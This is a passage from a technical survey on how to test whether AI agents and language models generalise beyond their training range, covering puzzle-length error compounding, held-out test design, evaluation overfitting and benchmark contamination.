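For a success rate of one half, this gives about 69 steps when p is 0.99 and 693 when p is 0.999. Two agents with nearly equal single-step scores can therefore differ tenfold in the length of task they can complete.

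The effect is largest when each increase in size multiplies the number of steps. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With d disks, this takes at least 2ᵈ − 1 moves.

| Disks | Moves | Success if p = 0.99 (%) | Success if p = 0.999 (%) | Success if p = 0.9999 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
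| 5 | 31 | 73 | 97 | 99.7 |
| 7 | 127 | 28 | 88 | 99 |
| 8 | 255 | 8 | 77 | 97 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003 | 36 | 90 |

The first of these success columns seems to collapse suddenly when plotted against the number of disks, even though the agent is equally reliable at every move.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

The Tower of Hanoi became the centre of a public argument in June 2025, when *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested language models on it and three other puzzles at increasing sizes. The others were Checkers Jumping (swapping two sets of counters along a line), Blocks World (rearranging stacks of blocks) and River Crossing. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present.

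The researchers mainly tested reasoning models, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Developers had trained these models with reinforcement learning to write out long reasoning before they answer. The researchers collected 25 answers from each model at each size, and a simulator checked every move.

Accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a puzzle size that depended on the model and the type of puzzle. In the Tower of Hanoi, the models began to fail at seven or eight disks. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in 18.2 per cent of attempts with eight disks, and its accuracy collapsed at nine. As the puzzles neared the size at which accuracy collapsed, the models began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their length limit. Giving them the solution algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or Checkers Jumping didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed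 general problem-solving abilities.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the design of the experiment. Each Tower of Hanoi move takes about ten tokens (short pieces of text) to write, so a limit of 64,000 tokens allows a full solution for roughly 12 disks. Some models stopped early and said they were avoiding an overlong answer. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a three-person boat, but the experiment counted these cases as failures. When Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, nearly all the answers were right, though there were few trials. Lawsen also conceded that the models' performance collapsed well before they reached the token limit.

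In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing with six or more pairs. They pointed out that the first mistake came early, around move 40 of 255 with eight disks and typically within the first 100 of 1,023 moves with ten. They also ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, which removes the randomness from its choice of words, and its accuracy still collapsed. In response to Lawsen's program, they noted that standard solutions are probably in the models' training data.

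The early mistakes count strongly against the token limit as the main cause, but they are compatible with slips. A model that errs once in a hundred moves will make its first mistake after about a hundred moves on average, however long the puzzle is. Temperature zero doesn't rule out slips, since the model can still work out the wrong move. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks but only after move 100 with ten, which is stronger evidence against a constant slip rate. If every move were equally reliable, adding disks would not make the first mistake come earlier.

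Failures in River Crossing are harder to explain by slips. Claude failed with three pairs, which takes 11 crossings, although it almost always completed the 31 moves of the Tower of Hanoi with five disks. If slips alone made it fail even half of the 11-step puzzles, it would have to make a mistake on about 6 per cent of steps, and it would then have only a 14 per cent chance of completing 31 moves.

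In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) reran the tests and found some support for each side. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, so that no answer had to be long, but it still began to fail at around eight disks. In River Crossing, they used only solvable puzzles, which can have any number of pairs if the boat holds at least four people, but no more than five pairs if it holds three. Gemini reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-person boat. It did worst with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where far fewer sequences of crossings are legal. The number of pairs was therefore a poor measure of difficulty.

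### Scoring the puzzles one move at a time

None of these experiments measured single moves separately. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) did, by starting a new request for every move in the Tower of Hanoi. Each request contained the current position, the previous move and the general strategy. The error rate per move stayed roughly constant as the number of disks increased. GPT-4.1 mini attempted the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves twice and got none of them wrong both times, as one would expect if its errors were rare and random.

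Random slips are easy to correct by voting. Meyerson and colleagues requested answers until one of them was k votes ahead. If each answer is right with probability p and all the wrong answers agree with each other, which is the worst case, the vote is right with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves. The researchers also discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, because these were wrong more often. The system then completed the 20-disk puzzle's 1,048,575 moves without an error. Because every request included the strategy, the result shows that the model could carry out the rule at that size, but not that it would have found the rule by itself.

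The same approach failed on Checkers Jumping. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) also supplied the strategy and scored each move. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of no more than 8 per cent on any move. On Checkers Jumping, it made almost no mistakes on most moves but got a few wrong more than half the time once there were 12 or more counters of each colour. GPT-5.2 had similar trouble with 15 of each. Voting can't correct these errors because most of the votes are wrong.

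These mistakes are too consistent to be random slips, but they don't clearly show a missing rule. Different models had trouble with different moves. Both o4-mini and GPT-5.2 did better on their hardest moves when they had to write out the next eight moves instead of one. Pushkin and Abbé combined such sequences to get o4-mini to solve puzzles with 13 counters of each colour, whereas asking for one move at a time had failed beyond 11. The models could therefore often find the right move when they worked through its consequences.

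Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but the chance that it had made no mistakes fell below half within 15 turns. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the conversation, models that answered without reasoning made more mistakes later, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not. A test that always starts from a correct position can therefore overstate how reliable a model is during a long task.

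Reasoning also let models do much longer calculations. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers in one answer with at least 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet.

The simple formula also assumes that slips are independent, and Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that it fitted their data poorly. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 an exact algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi, shuffled the disks' labels to prevent recall of known solutions, and asked for the first c moves. Accuracy still collapsed as c grew. They propose that small errors build up in attention, the mechanism that weighs how much each earlier token matters, until the total crosses a threshold and the model writes a wrong token. Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and the number q of directions in which an error can plausibly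 go:

$$a = \frac{1}{\Gamma(q/2)}\,\gamma\!\left(\frac{q}{2}, \frac{q}{2rc^2}\right)$$

Here γ is the incomplete gamma function. When q = 2, the formula simplifies to 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)). With r = 0.0001, accuracy is 98 per cent at 50 moves, 63 per cent at 100 and 22 per cent at 200. If slips were independent and accuracy at 100 moves were the same 63 per cent, it would be 80 per cent at 50 and 40 per cent at 200. When errors accumulate, accuracy therefore stays high for longer and then falls more steeply than it does with independent slips, even though the procedure never changes.

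The formula fitted well on most of the eight tasks, although a good fit doesn't prove the explanation behind it. The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths. When they made it follow one digit-by-digit procedure, the formula fitted again. If they are right, the errors in ordinary addition came partly from the model not using a single rule for all lengths.

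Some researchers still read a sudden collapse as a sign that the rule is missing. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles and again found abrupt drops. They argue that real algorithmic reasoning should decline gradually. But they also use the formula pⁿ to explain why accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi should collapse sharply, so a sudden drop alone doesn't show whether the rule is missing or applied unreliably.

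### When the inputs take unfamiliar values

A network can also fail because the numbers it receives are unlike those in training, even if the right behaviour is the same. In *Task Generalisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Schäfer (2022) studied this with simulated warehouse robots that fetch and deliver shelves. The robots trained in a warehouse with shelf blocks 8 units high, then worked in warehouses with blocks 2 to 15 units high.

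Robots that received their absolute coordinates failed to generalise at all. In a taller warehouse, the coordinates exceed anything in training, so the network never learned how to respond to them. Robots that instead received an image of the 5-by-5 area around them did much better in the new warehouses. Training on blocks from 3 to 10 units high helped both kinds of robot, mainly in warehouses within that range.

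As a direct control, a tester could keep the training warehouse and add 100 to every coordinate, which moves the origin but leaves the layout and the task unchanged. If the robots then fail, the unfamiliar numbers are enough to explain the failure. If they succeed there but fail in a taller warehouse, something other than unfamiliar numbers caused the failure.

However, changing the inputs can also solve part of the task for the agent. A local image of a tall warehouse looks much like one of a short warehouse, so using local images makes a test beyond the training range closer to a familiar task. In an extreme case, the designer could give the heap-game agent the remainder after dividing the heap by 4. The agent would then play perfectly from heaps of any size, but the designer would have supplied most of the rule.

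Even with local images, the robots did poorly when Schäfer moved them to a larger warehouse with a different layout. None delivered more than a few shelves, and they often got stuck. Schäfer then trained them further in the new warehouse and compared them with robots that had trained only there. After about 20 million extra steps, the robots with earlier training did significantly better. They had therefore learned something useful in the smaller warehouses, but the result doesn't show that it was a general rule for finding and delivering shelves.

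### What these explanations do not excuse

A defender of almost any agent could find an excuse after a bad result. They could claim that even the agent that memorised the heap game knows the rule but gets two moves out of three wrong. Its score doesn't support that claim, because an agent that guesses among three moves does equally well. To avoid such excuses, a tester should choose the controls before the test and compare single-step scores with guessing.

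The controls in the Amidar, Atari and relay experiments have already ruled out one explanation, that most of the failures occurred only because the tests were harder.

The reason for a failure may not matter at first to someone who has to use the system, but it matters to anyone trying to fix it. A robot that gets stuck delivers no shelves, whatever the cause, and an agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time fails 63 per cent of hundred-step tasks. An extra sensor can reveal a hidden parameter, and voting can remove random errors, but more votes won't correct a move that the model usually gets wrong.

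## How to build a test that lies outside the training range

Researchers who disagree about what an agent learned often disagree about whether the test was new to it. An agent that starts every heap game from 20 stones still encounters smaller heaps, such as 13, as stones are removed. A tester therefore needs to know everything that training could produce and keep the held-out tasks from influencing the agent in any other way.

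### Listing what varies

The tester should list every parameter of the task and the values it took in training, including parameters that nobody set on purpose. In Zhou and Riis's experiments, for example, every game of five-heap Nim started from heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. Moves only remove stones, so the first heap never held more than one stone. Reversing the heaps to 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1 gives mathematically the same game, but most of its positions would be new to a network that reads the heaps in order. A tester who listed only the number of heaps and the largest heap size would have counted the reversed board as inside the training range.

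The training data can also contain accidental patterns. The teacher in *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* always used the first heap that offered a winning move, which made some kinds of position more common than others. So the paper doesn't claim that the network would play correctly if the heaps were reordered.

Control tasks have more parameters to list. *Contextualize Me* (2022) introduced CARL, a library of standard control tasks and games with 145 adjustable parameters in total. For a language model, the list would also have to cover the pretraining text, which may already contain the test problems.

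### A split for the heap game

Suppose players may take any number of stones up to a limit that changes between games, and the agent sees the heap size and a list of legal moves. The table shows one way to divide the games.

| Set | Move limit | Starting heap |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 3, 4 and 6 | 1 to 40 |
| Training | 7 | 1 to 20 |
| New combination | 7 | 21 to 40 |
| Interior gap | 5 | 1 to 40 |
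| Below the range | 2 | 1 to 40 |
| Above the range | 8, 9 and 12 | 1 to 40 |
| Larger heaps | 3, 4 and 6 | 41 to 60, 141 to 160, 301 to 320 |
| Both outside | 9 | 41 to 60, 141 to 160, 301 to 320 |
| New problem type | one or four stones only | 1 to 40 |

The interior gap is in the move limit because a gap in the starting heaps, such as 15 to 18, would hold nothing out. The agent would still meet those heaps in training, during games that started from larger ones. A gap in the limit does test generalisation, because an agent that treats a limit of five as if it were four should do badly. Its rule would give the right move from only 8 of the 34 winnable heaps up to 40, which is little better than guessing.

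The larger heaps come in blocks of 20 rather than as single round numbers because heaps of 80, 160 and 320 are all lost positions under limits of three and four, so no first move from them could be right or wrong.

An agent trained with limits up to seven has never taken more than seven stones, so its network has had no practice at choosing larger moves. With a limit of nine, the right move is to take nine from a heap of 29 but three from a heap of 23. Scoring these two kinds of position separately shows whether the agent fails only when it needs an unpractised move. The tester should also compare each score with chance, because a guess is right about one time in two with a limit of two, but about one time in twelve with a limit of twelve.

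### Gaps and ends

An agent that can handle values between those it was trained on may still fail outside that range. Lee and Kwon (2024), in *Episodic Future Thinking Mechanism for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested both cases in simulated motorway traffic. They describe each driver's character by weights on three parts of the reward, so some drivers favour speed and others safety. They trained one policy to drive in many different characters. To infer another driver's character, their system searches for the weights that make the policy best match that driver's actions.

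In one test, the system trained on weights from 0 to 0.6 and from 0.8 to 1.0, then had to identify drivers at 0.65, 0.70 and 0.75. Its estimates were close to the true values. In the other test, it trained on weights from 0.2 to 0.8 and had to identify drivers at 0, 0.1, 0.9 and 1.0. Its estimates were slightly worse but still close.

This doesn't quite show that ends are harder than gaps, because no test point in the gap was more than 0.1 from a trained value, while two of the four points at the ends were 0.2 away. A fairer comparison would use equal distances. The experiment also measured how well the system recognised other drivers' characters, and a policy could pass that test without driving well at the same weights.

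### One parameter at a time, then several

Unlike Packer and colleagues in their Extreme version, the tester should first move one parameter at a time, and only then several together.

A combination of values can be new to an agent even if the agent has trained on each value separately. Kirk and colleagues give an example in which training varies either friction from 0.5 to 1 while gravity stays at 1, or gravity from 0.5 to 1 while friction stays at 1. The agent has trained with friction of 0.5 and with gravity of 0.5, but never with both at once. A tester who checked each range separately would count that combination as inside the training range.

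Their survey describes three shapes that the training settings can take when two parameters vary:

- **A full rectangle.** Each parameter varies independently, so every combination within the two ranges can occur.
- **Two broad bands.** The ranges are linked, which leaves out some combinations, but both parameters still vary together to some extent.
- **Two thin lines.** Only one parameter varies at a time, as in the friction example, so the agent never sees how the two interact.

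Kirk and colleagues use the term "combinatorial interpolation" for a test on the combinations missing from the second and third shapes. They define these combinations as points inside the convex hull of the training settings, the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. In the friction example, however, the hull is a triangle in which friction and gravity add up to at least 1.5, so two of their example combinations, 0.5 with 0.5 and 0.5 with 0.9, lie outside it. The tester should therefore say whether "inside" means inside each separate range or inside the hull.

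*Contextualize Me* used all three shapes to train agents on CartPole, varying the pole's length and the time between decisions. The agents did fairly well inside the rectangle and in some areas beyond it. None handled new combinations reliably, whether or not they could observe the parameters. Long gaps between decisions were hardest when the pole was also very short or very long.

Changes to two parameters can also partly cancel out. When the researchers varied gravity and pole length together, agents that couldn't observe either value did much better, and the researchers suspected that this cancellation was the reason. A pole's tendency to fall depends on gravity divided by length, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. A setting far outside the training range on both parameters may therefore require behaviour the agent already learned in training.

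*Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) separately reports tests with one parameter inside its training range and the other outside. However, its extrapolation category combines tests that change one parameter with tests that change both, which makes it harder to tell whether a failure came from changing both together.

### Testing at increasing distances

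A single test outside the training range can show whether performance drops there, but tests at several distances from the range are needed to show how quickly it drops. Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019) measured this decline in *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In one experiment, they trained PPO agents to make a two-legged robot walk, then tested them while varying mass, friction, gravity and wind more and more widely around the defaults.

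| Spread of test settings | Return, trained at the default | Return, trained with a spread of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,725 | 3,418 |
| 0.2 | 3,229 | 2,985 |
| 0.4 | 2,462 | 2,468 |

Testing only at 0.4 would have suggested that varied training made no difference. Across the full set of tests, agents with varied training started lower and declined more slowly, although the uncertainty on each figure is several hundred points.

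To compare agents with a single number, Zhao and colleagues add up the returns η at each spread σₙ and multiply by the step Δσ between spreads, which gives the area under the curve:

$$\text{AUC}(\pi) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \Delta\sigma \, \eta_{\sigma_n}(\pi)$$

The result depends on how far the test values lie outside the training range. A wider spread of values still includes many that are close to the default. If a parameter follows a normal distribution centred on its default with a standard deviation of 0.4, about 38 per cent of its values fall within 0.2 of the default.

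Testing at fixed values avoids this dilution. *Dreaming of Many Worlds* (2024) trained CartPole agents on pole lengths from 0.35 to 0.75 and tested them at 14 lengths from 0.1 to 1.0, with five below the training range, four inside it and five above it.

An average over fixed test values can still mislead. *Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies* (2023) trained agents at pole lengths of 1, 4 and 6 and tested them at 301 evenly spaced lengths from 0.1 to 10. Of these, 151 lie between the shortest and longest trained lengths, 122 are longer and only 28 are shorter. An agent that failed completely on every pole shorter than 1 would lose at most about a tenth of its average reward.

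Mráz and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Dynamic Context Scheduling*, show the scores at each pole length and group the lengths by whether they fall below, inside or above the training range. They also control how densely the training values fill that range. Their smallest set contains only the midpoint, the next adds both ends, and each later set adds the midpoints between neighbouring values. From the second set on, adding values makes the range denser but leaves its ends fixed, so any change in the scores outside it cannot come from moving the boundary.

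### Separating distance from difficulty

Blüml and colleagues made some Atari games easier so that extra difficulty couldn't explain a lower score. A tester can do the same with a numerical range by including held-out values that make the task easier. An agent that succeeds on these and fails only on the harder ones may lack the skill that the harder ones require.

Which tasks are easier depends on the parameter. Mráz and Biedenkapp chose pole length because very short and very long poles are both difficult, for different reasons, whereas changing gravity or the force of each push usually makes the task hard at only one end of the range. Gravity and push force are therefore useful for this check. In CartPole, *Contextualize Me* also suggests shortening the time between decisions, which gives the agent more chances to correct a mistake.

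The same researchers trained agents on the ordinary version of a pendulum task and changed one parameter at a time, from 0.1 to 2.2 times its default. Changing the largest possible starting angle made almost no difference. The task was hard when the pendulum's top speed was limited to less than 0.7 times its default, but abruptly became easier above that point. Changing a parameter in equal steps therefore doesn't raise or lower the difficulty evenly.

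The tester needs specialist agents for values inside the training range as well as outside it. *Contextualize Me* trained one CartPole agent on 64 pole lengths and a separate specialist for each length. The general agent completed about 40 per cent fewer episodes than the specialists, although it had trained on all of those lengths. If it fell short of specialists by the same amount outside the range, distance from the range would not be the cause.

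### Holding out whole problem types

A tester can hold out values between or beyond the trained ones only when those values have an order, as pole lengths and move limits do. Rules such as "take up to three stones" and "take one or four stones" have no order and nothing between them, so the tester has to leave one set of rules out of training entirely.

Kirk and colleagues expect agents to generalise most easily to values between those they were trained on, less easily to values beyond an ordered range, and least easily to entirely new values of an unordered factor. They also expect generalisation to become harder as more factors leave their training ranges. This ranking is a judgement from the literature, and particular tasks may not follow it.

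Testers should score new problem types separately from larger numbers. The heap-game split tests the new rules on heaps of up to 40, so the method changes but the numbers stay familiar. OMEGA's complexity cutoff keeps the problem type the same and raises the complexity level. Once testers have results for each change alone, they can combine a new problem type with larger numbers.

### Why random seeds cannot test extrapolation

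Many benchmarks generate levels from a random seed, as CoinRun does. Kirk and colleagues set out three ways to use them:

- **One training level.** The agent trains on a single seed and the test covers the full set. They found no benchmark that uses only seeds and takes this approach, probably because it is so hard.
- **A small set of training levels.** The test again covers all seeds, which shows whether the agent memorised its training levels.
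- **Almost all levels.** The agent trains on everything except a few held-out seeds, which is a weaker test of memorisation.

Testing an agent on new seeds doesn't test extrapolation, because a larger seed number doesn't make a level any further from the training set. The generator draws widths, obstacles and enemies from the same ranges for seed 10,001 as for seed 12, so new seeds give new samples from the same distribution.

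To test an agent on larger mazes, the tester has to either set the maze size directly or measure it in every generated level and split the levels by size. Kirk and colleagues recommend environments in which the tester sets the factors under study and the generator fills in the rest at random. This keeps the variety that prevents memorisation and lets the tester choose values that training never included.

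### KAGE-Bench

*KAGE-Bench* (Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of control to what an agent sees. Its environment is a simple platform game with 93 adjustable parameters. It has 34 pairs of training and test settings in six groups: the agent's appearance, the background, distracting objects, lighting effects, image filters and the colour of the layout. Each pair changes one visual factor and keeps the physics and the reward the same.

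The researchers trained PPO agents with ten random seeds for each pair. The table gives some of the losses, as a percentage of the score in the training setting.

| Training setting → test setting | Distance lost (%) | Success lost (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Skeleton character → clown character | 1.0 | 8.3 |
| Red, green and blue backgrounds → purple, lime and indigo | 2.0 | 18.8 |
| Black background → purple, lime and indigo | 61.2 | 98.9 |
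| Cyan layout → red layout | 4.0 | 62.8 |
| No distractors → seven that look like the agent | 12.8 | 92.0 |

The two background rows have the same test colours, so the large difference between their results comes from the training colours. The choice of score matters in the layout row because agents travelled almost as far as before but often stopped just short of the distance that counts as success.

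Most of these changes concern colours and images, which have no natural order, but the number of distractors does have one. Cherepanov and colleagues trained agents with no distractors, then tested them with eight different numbers of distractors from 0 to 11. Success fell progressively as the number rose.

Keeping the physics fixed does not guarantee equal difficulty, since heavy image noise can hide an obstacle from any player. Even a policy that always runs right and jumps succeeds 59 per cent of the time in this game, though with a very poor reward, so the researchers consider success and reward together.

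The 34 pairs were chosen after a trial run with the same kind of PPO agent, to include both large and small losses. The average loss is therefore a poor measure of how often visual changes cause failure in general, but the selection doesn't affect comparisons within a pair.

### Evaluation overfitting

Even a well-designed split stops working if developers tune the agent to the test. *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* (Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues, 2011) defines evaluation overfitting as doing well in an evaluation but not in the target distribution, the set of conditions the result is supposed to represent. In the extreme case, a designer could hard-code the best policy for MountainCar, and the resulting program would beat every program that had to learn it.

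Fitting, unlike overfitting, is desirable. It means specialising in the target distribution at the expense of everything else. Suppose an agent plays perfectly with heaps of up to 20 stones and badly with larger ones. It has fitted its target if nobody needs it to play larger heaps, but it has overfitted if the target includes them and the evaluation doesn't. A tester must therefore state the target before anyone can tell whether the agent has fitted or overfitted.

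Whiteson and colleagues propose three kinds of test, all of which use many environments:

- **Open.** The designer knows the distribution of environments and can practise on as many samples as they like. The test uses fresh samples. This prevents tuning to one environment, but the designer can still tune to the distribution, which is a problem if it only approximates the target.
- **Secret.** The designer gets a fixed set of practice environments and never learns the distribution behind them. This gives better protection but needs a trusted third party, so it suits competitions better than comparisons over many years.
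- **Meta-generalised.** Each round first draws a distribution and then draws environments from it. The designer can know the whole procedure without knowing which distribution will come up. The drawback is the number of trials it needs.

A tester could apply the third idea to numerical ranges by drawing a new training range and a new held-out range each round. A method that did well across many rounds would be good at extrapolating in general, not just on one split.

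To demonstrate the open test, Whiteson and colleagues compared three learning methods that divide the range of possible observations into tiles. An adaptive method had to work out the range, another used a fixed range wide enough for every environment, and a third was given the exact range each time. They tried 3,024 configurations of each method on 25 environments, then ran each method's best configuration once in each of 100 new environments. The adaptive method beat the fixed one and roughly matched the one given the exact range, though the researchers acknowledge that they designed the environments to favour the adaptive method. All 125 environments also came from one distribution, so the experiment shows how to separate tuning from testing but not how to test extrapolation.

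### What to fix before opening the held-out set

Choosing between agents by their held-out scores fits the choice to those tasks, even if no agent trained on them. Suppose 20 agents all have a true success rate of 60 per cent outside the range, and each plays 100 test episodes. The best agent will score about 69 per cent on average by luck alone, but would average 60 per cent in a new test. If the agents' true success rates differ, the choice also favours whichever agent happens to suit those particular held-out values.

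The tester should fix the held-out values and problem types, the scoring method, the baselines, the training settings and the number of runs in advance.

One decision is how to scale the agent's inputs. If the tester scales pole length so that the largest test value becomes 1, the agent's design includes information about the test range. Mráz and Biedenkapp instead scaled by the limits of a plausible sensor, which extended beyond all their test values.

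The other is which saved version of the agent to test. Mráz and Biedenkapp always report the last one, because choosing the best would require knowing the held-out scores. This made a visible difference because, with ordinary training, performance on long poles often peaked early and then fell. Cherepanov and colleagues instead report the highest score reached at any point in training. That is reasonable for their question, which is whether a method can ever handle a change, but it overstates the performance a user would get without access to the test.

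Mráz and Biedenkapp were less strict when they searched for schedules that change the pole's length during training. An automatic search compared 240 schedules by their best average score over the test lengths, including those outside the training range. When they retrained the top 20 with more random seeds, the ranking changed substantially and some schedules scored below ordinary training. The new seeds reduced the effect of luck, but the test lengths were the same, so the schedules that still did well may suit those lengths in particular.

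A designer who wants to tune an agent for extrapolation needs a separate set of tasks outside the training range. In the heap game, these could use a move limit of eight, with limits of nine and twelve kept for the final test. The agent's design then depends on results at eight, so only higher limits still count as outside the training range.

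## Whether changed numbers are new to a pretrained language model

Suppose a language model is trained by reinforcement learning on sums of up to five digits and then tested on eight-digit sums. These would be new to an agent trained from scratch, but the language model may have seen many of them already, because its pretraining text includes accounts, statistical tables and worked examples. A task is out-of-distribution only if it was absent or very rare in every stage of training, and the range used in reinforcement learning describes only the last stage.

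Pretraining can help a model with a held-out task in two ways. The training text may contain the test problem itself or its answer, which is called contamination. It may also contain other problems of the same size, which train the model on that size without revealing the test answer. A tester can prevent contamination by writing new problems, but if these are eight-digit sums, the model may still have trained on other eight-digit sums.

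Few testers can search the pretraining data, which is 36 trillion tokens for the largest Qwen models, so most rely on indirect checks. The simplest is to test the base model on the held-out values before reinforcement learning begins. A high score shows that the model could already handle those values, but a low score is weaker evidence that it couldn't, because the pass@k experiments showed that a base model can have a skill it rarely shows.

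### Completing a problem from its opening words

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, looked for contamination by giving models only the first part of published mathematics problems. One problem in MATH500 is to find how many whole numbers n greater than 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. Qwen2.5-7B received the first 40 per cent of the text, which ends before 2²⁴ appears. It wrote the rest of the question word for word and answered it correctly. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size from another family, continued with a different question about divisors.

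The table shows how often each model, given the first 60 per cent of a problem, reproduced the rest exactly. AMC is another American mathematics competition.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Llama 3.1 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0 |
| Minerva | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

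The Qwen2.5 models could not complete any of the problems in the last two sets, which appeared after the models did. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right final answer to 53.6 per cent of the incomplete problems, compared with 2.4 per cent for Llama.

The comparison with Llama is useful because the end of a question is sometimes easy to guess. Given 80 per cent of the text, Llama completed 17.8 per cent of the MATH500 problems and even 10 per cent of those from AIME 2025. A completion rate near zero makes word-for-word memorisation unlikely, but the model might still have seen a translation or a closely related problem.

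These results affect some of the evidence for the selection view, because the Qwen base model in the experiments by Yue and colleagues may have solved some MATH500 problems by recall. Recall is less likely to explain their result on Minerva, where the Qwen models tested by Wu and colleagues could complete almost nothing, although Yue and colleagues used a larger model there.

### Random rewards and fresh arithmetic

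Contamination may also explain why several groups had found that Qwen models improved at mathematics even when the rewards in training were random or wrong. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with GRPO. One version gave each answer a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability. Another rewarded answers that matched a wrong answer the model often gave. Both noticeably raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH500 but left Llama's about the same or lowered it.

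Much of Qwen's apparent improvement came from adapting to the official chat template. The base model did much worse when the researchers wrapped each problem in that template.

The researchers considered two explanations for the rest. Either training on random rewards helped Qwen retrieve answers it had memorised, or Qwen was so good at mathematics that almost any training would help. If the second explanation were true, random rewards should also help on problems Qwen had never seen. To test this, they wrote a program that builds arithmetic expressions from the whole numbers 0 to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. The collection, RandomCalculation, has 1,000 problems at each length from 1 to 20 steps.

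The answers are often long decimals, so a model would rarely earn a reward for an exact match. The researchers instead gave partial credit for an answer a when the correct answer is b:

$$r = 1 - 0.5 \cdot \min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5 \cdot \min\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the correct answer is 100, an answer of 100.4 earns about 0.80 and an answer of 150 earns 0.25.

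The researchers trained Qwen on 700 five-step problems and tested it on the other 300, and did the same separately with ten-step problems. Qwen improved steadily when the rewards were correct. With random or wrong rewards, training was unstable and any gains were small, especially on the ten-step problems. When the researchers reversed the reward, so that better answers received a lower reward, performance quickly collapsed.

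Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to GRPO's limit on how far one update can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20 per cent, a token with probability 0.5 can move between 0.4 and 0.6. For a token with probability 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which is above the maximum possible probability, so only the lower limit takes effect. Random rewards therefore tend to strengthen whatever the model was already confident about, which on MATH500 would include memorised answers.

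This explanation fits the results, but besides being new, RandomCalculation has different problems, long decimal answers and a different reward. A model could also be confident about a useful way of reasoning instead of a remembered answer. Shao and colleagues, whose experiment Wu and colleagues repeated, had suggested that random rewards bring out Qwen's habit of reasoning in computer code. A closer comparison would keep the MATH500 problems and change only their numbers.

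After training with correct rewards, Qwen's average result on RandomCalculation exceeded the base model's best of 16 attempts. Wu and colleagues conclude that training took Qwen beyond the base model's limits. But the results of Yue and colleagues suggest that 16 attempts may be too few to find those limits. The test problems were also no longer than the training problems, so they did not test a larger range.

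### New numbers in published problems

In *VAR-MATH*, Yao, Cheng and Tan (2025) changed the numbers in problems from AMC 2023, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. In one problem, two cyclists start 45 miles apart and ride towards each other at 18 and 12 miles per hour, and the question is how far the first has travelled when they meet. They replaced the speeds with variables X and Y and worked out the general answer, 45X/(X + Y), which gives 27 miles for the original speeds. They could then choose new speeds and compute the answer. They managed this for 86 of the 100 problems, with up to five variants of each.

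They scored the results in two ways. Let xₖ be 1 if the model solves variant k and 0 if it doesn't. For a problem with K variants,

$$\text{loose} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} x_k, \qquad \text{strict} = \prod_{k=1}^{K} x_k$$

The loose score is the share of variants the model solves, and the strict score is 1 only if it solves all of them. The researchers collected several responses to each variant, repeatedly drew one response per variant at random, and averaged the scores. The table gives results for two base models, four models trained further with reinforcement learning, and two of the strongest models of mid-2025.

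| Model | AMC 2023: original (%) | Loose (%) | Strict (%) | AIME 2025: original (%) | Loose (%) | Strict (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-MATH-7B (base) | 36.9 | 22.7 | 2.0 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 0.0 |
| Oat-Zero-7B | 65.6 | 54.4 | 36.8 | 9.2 | 8.4 | 1.2 |
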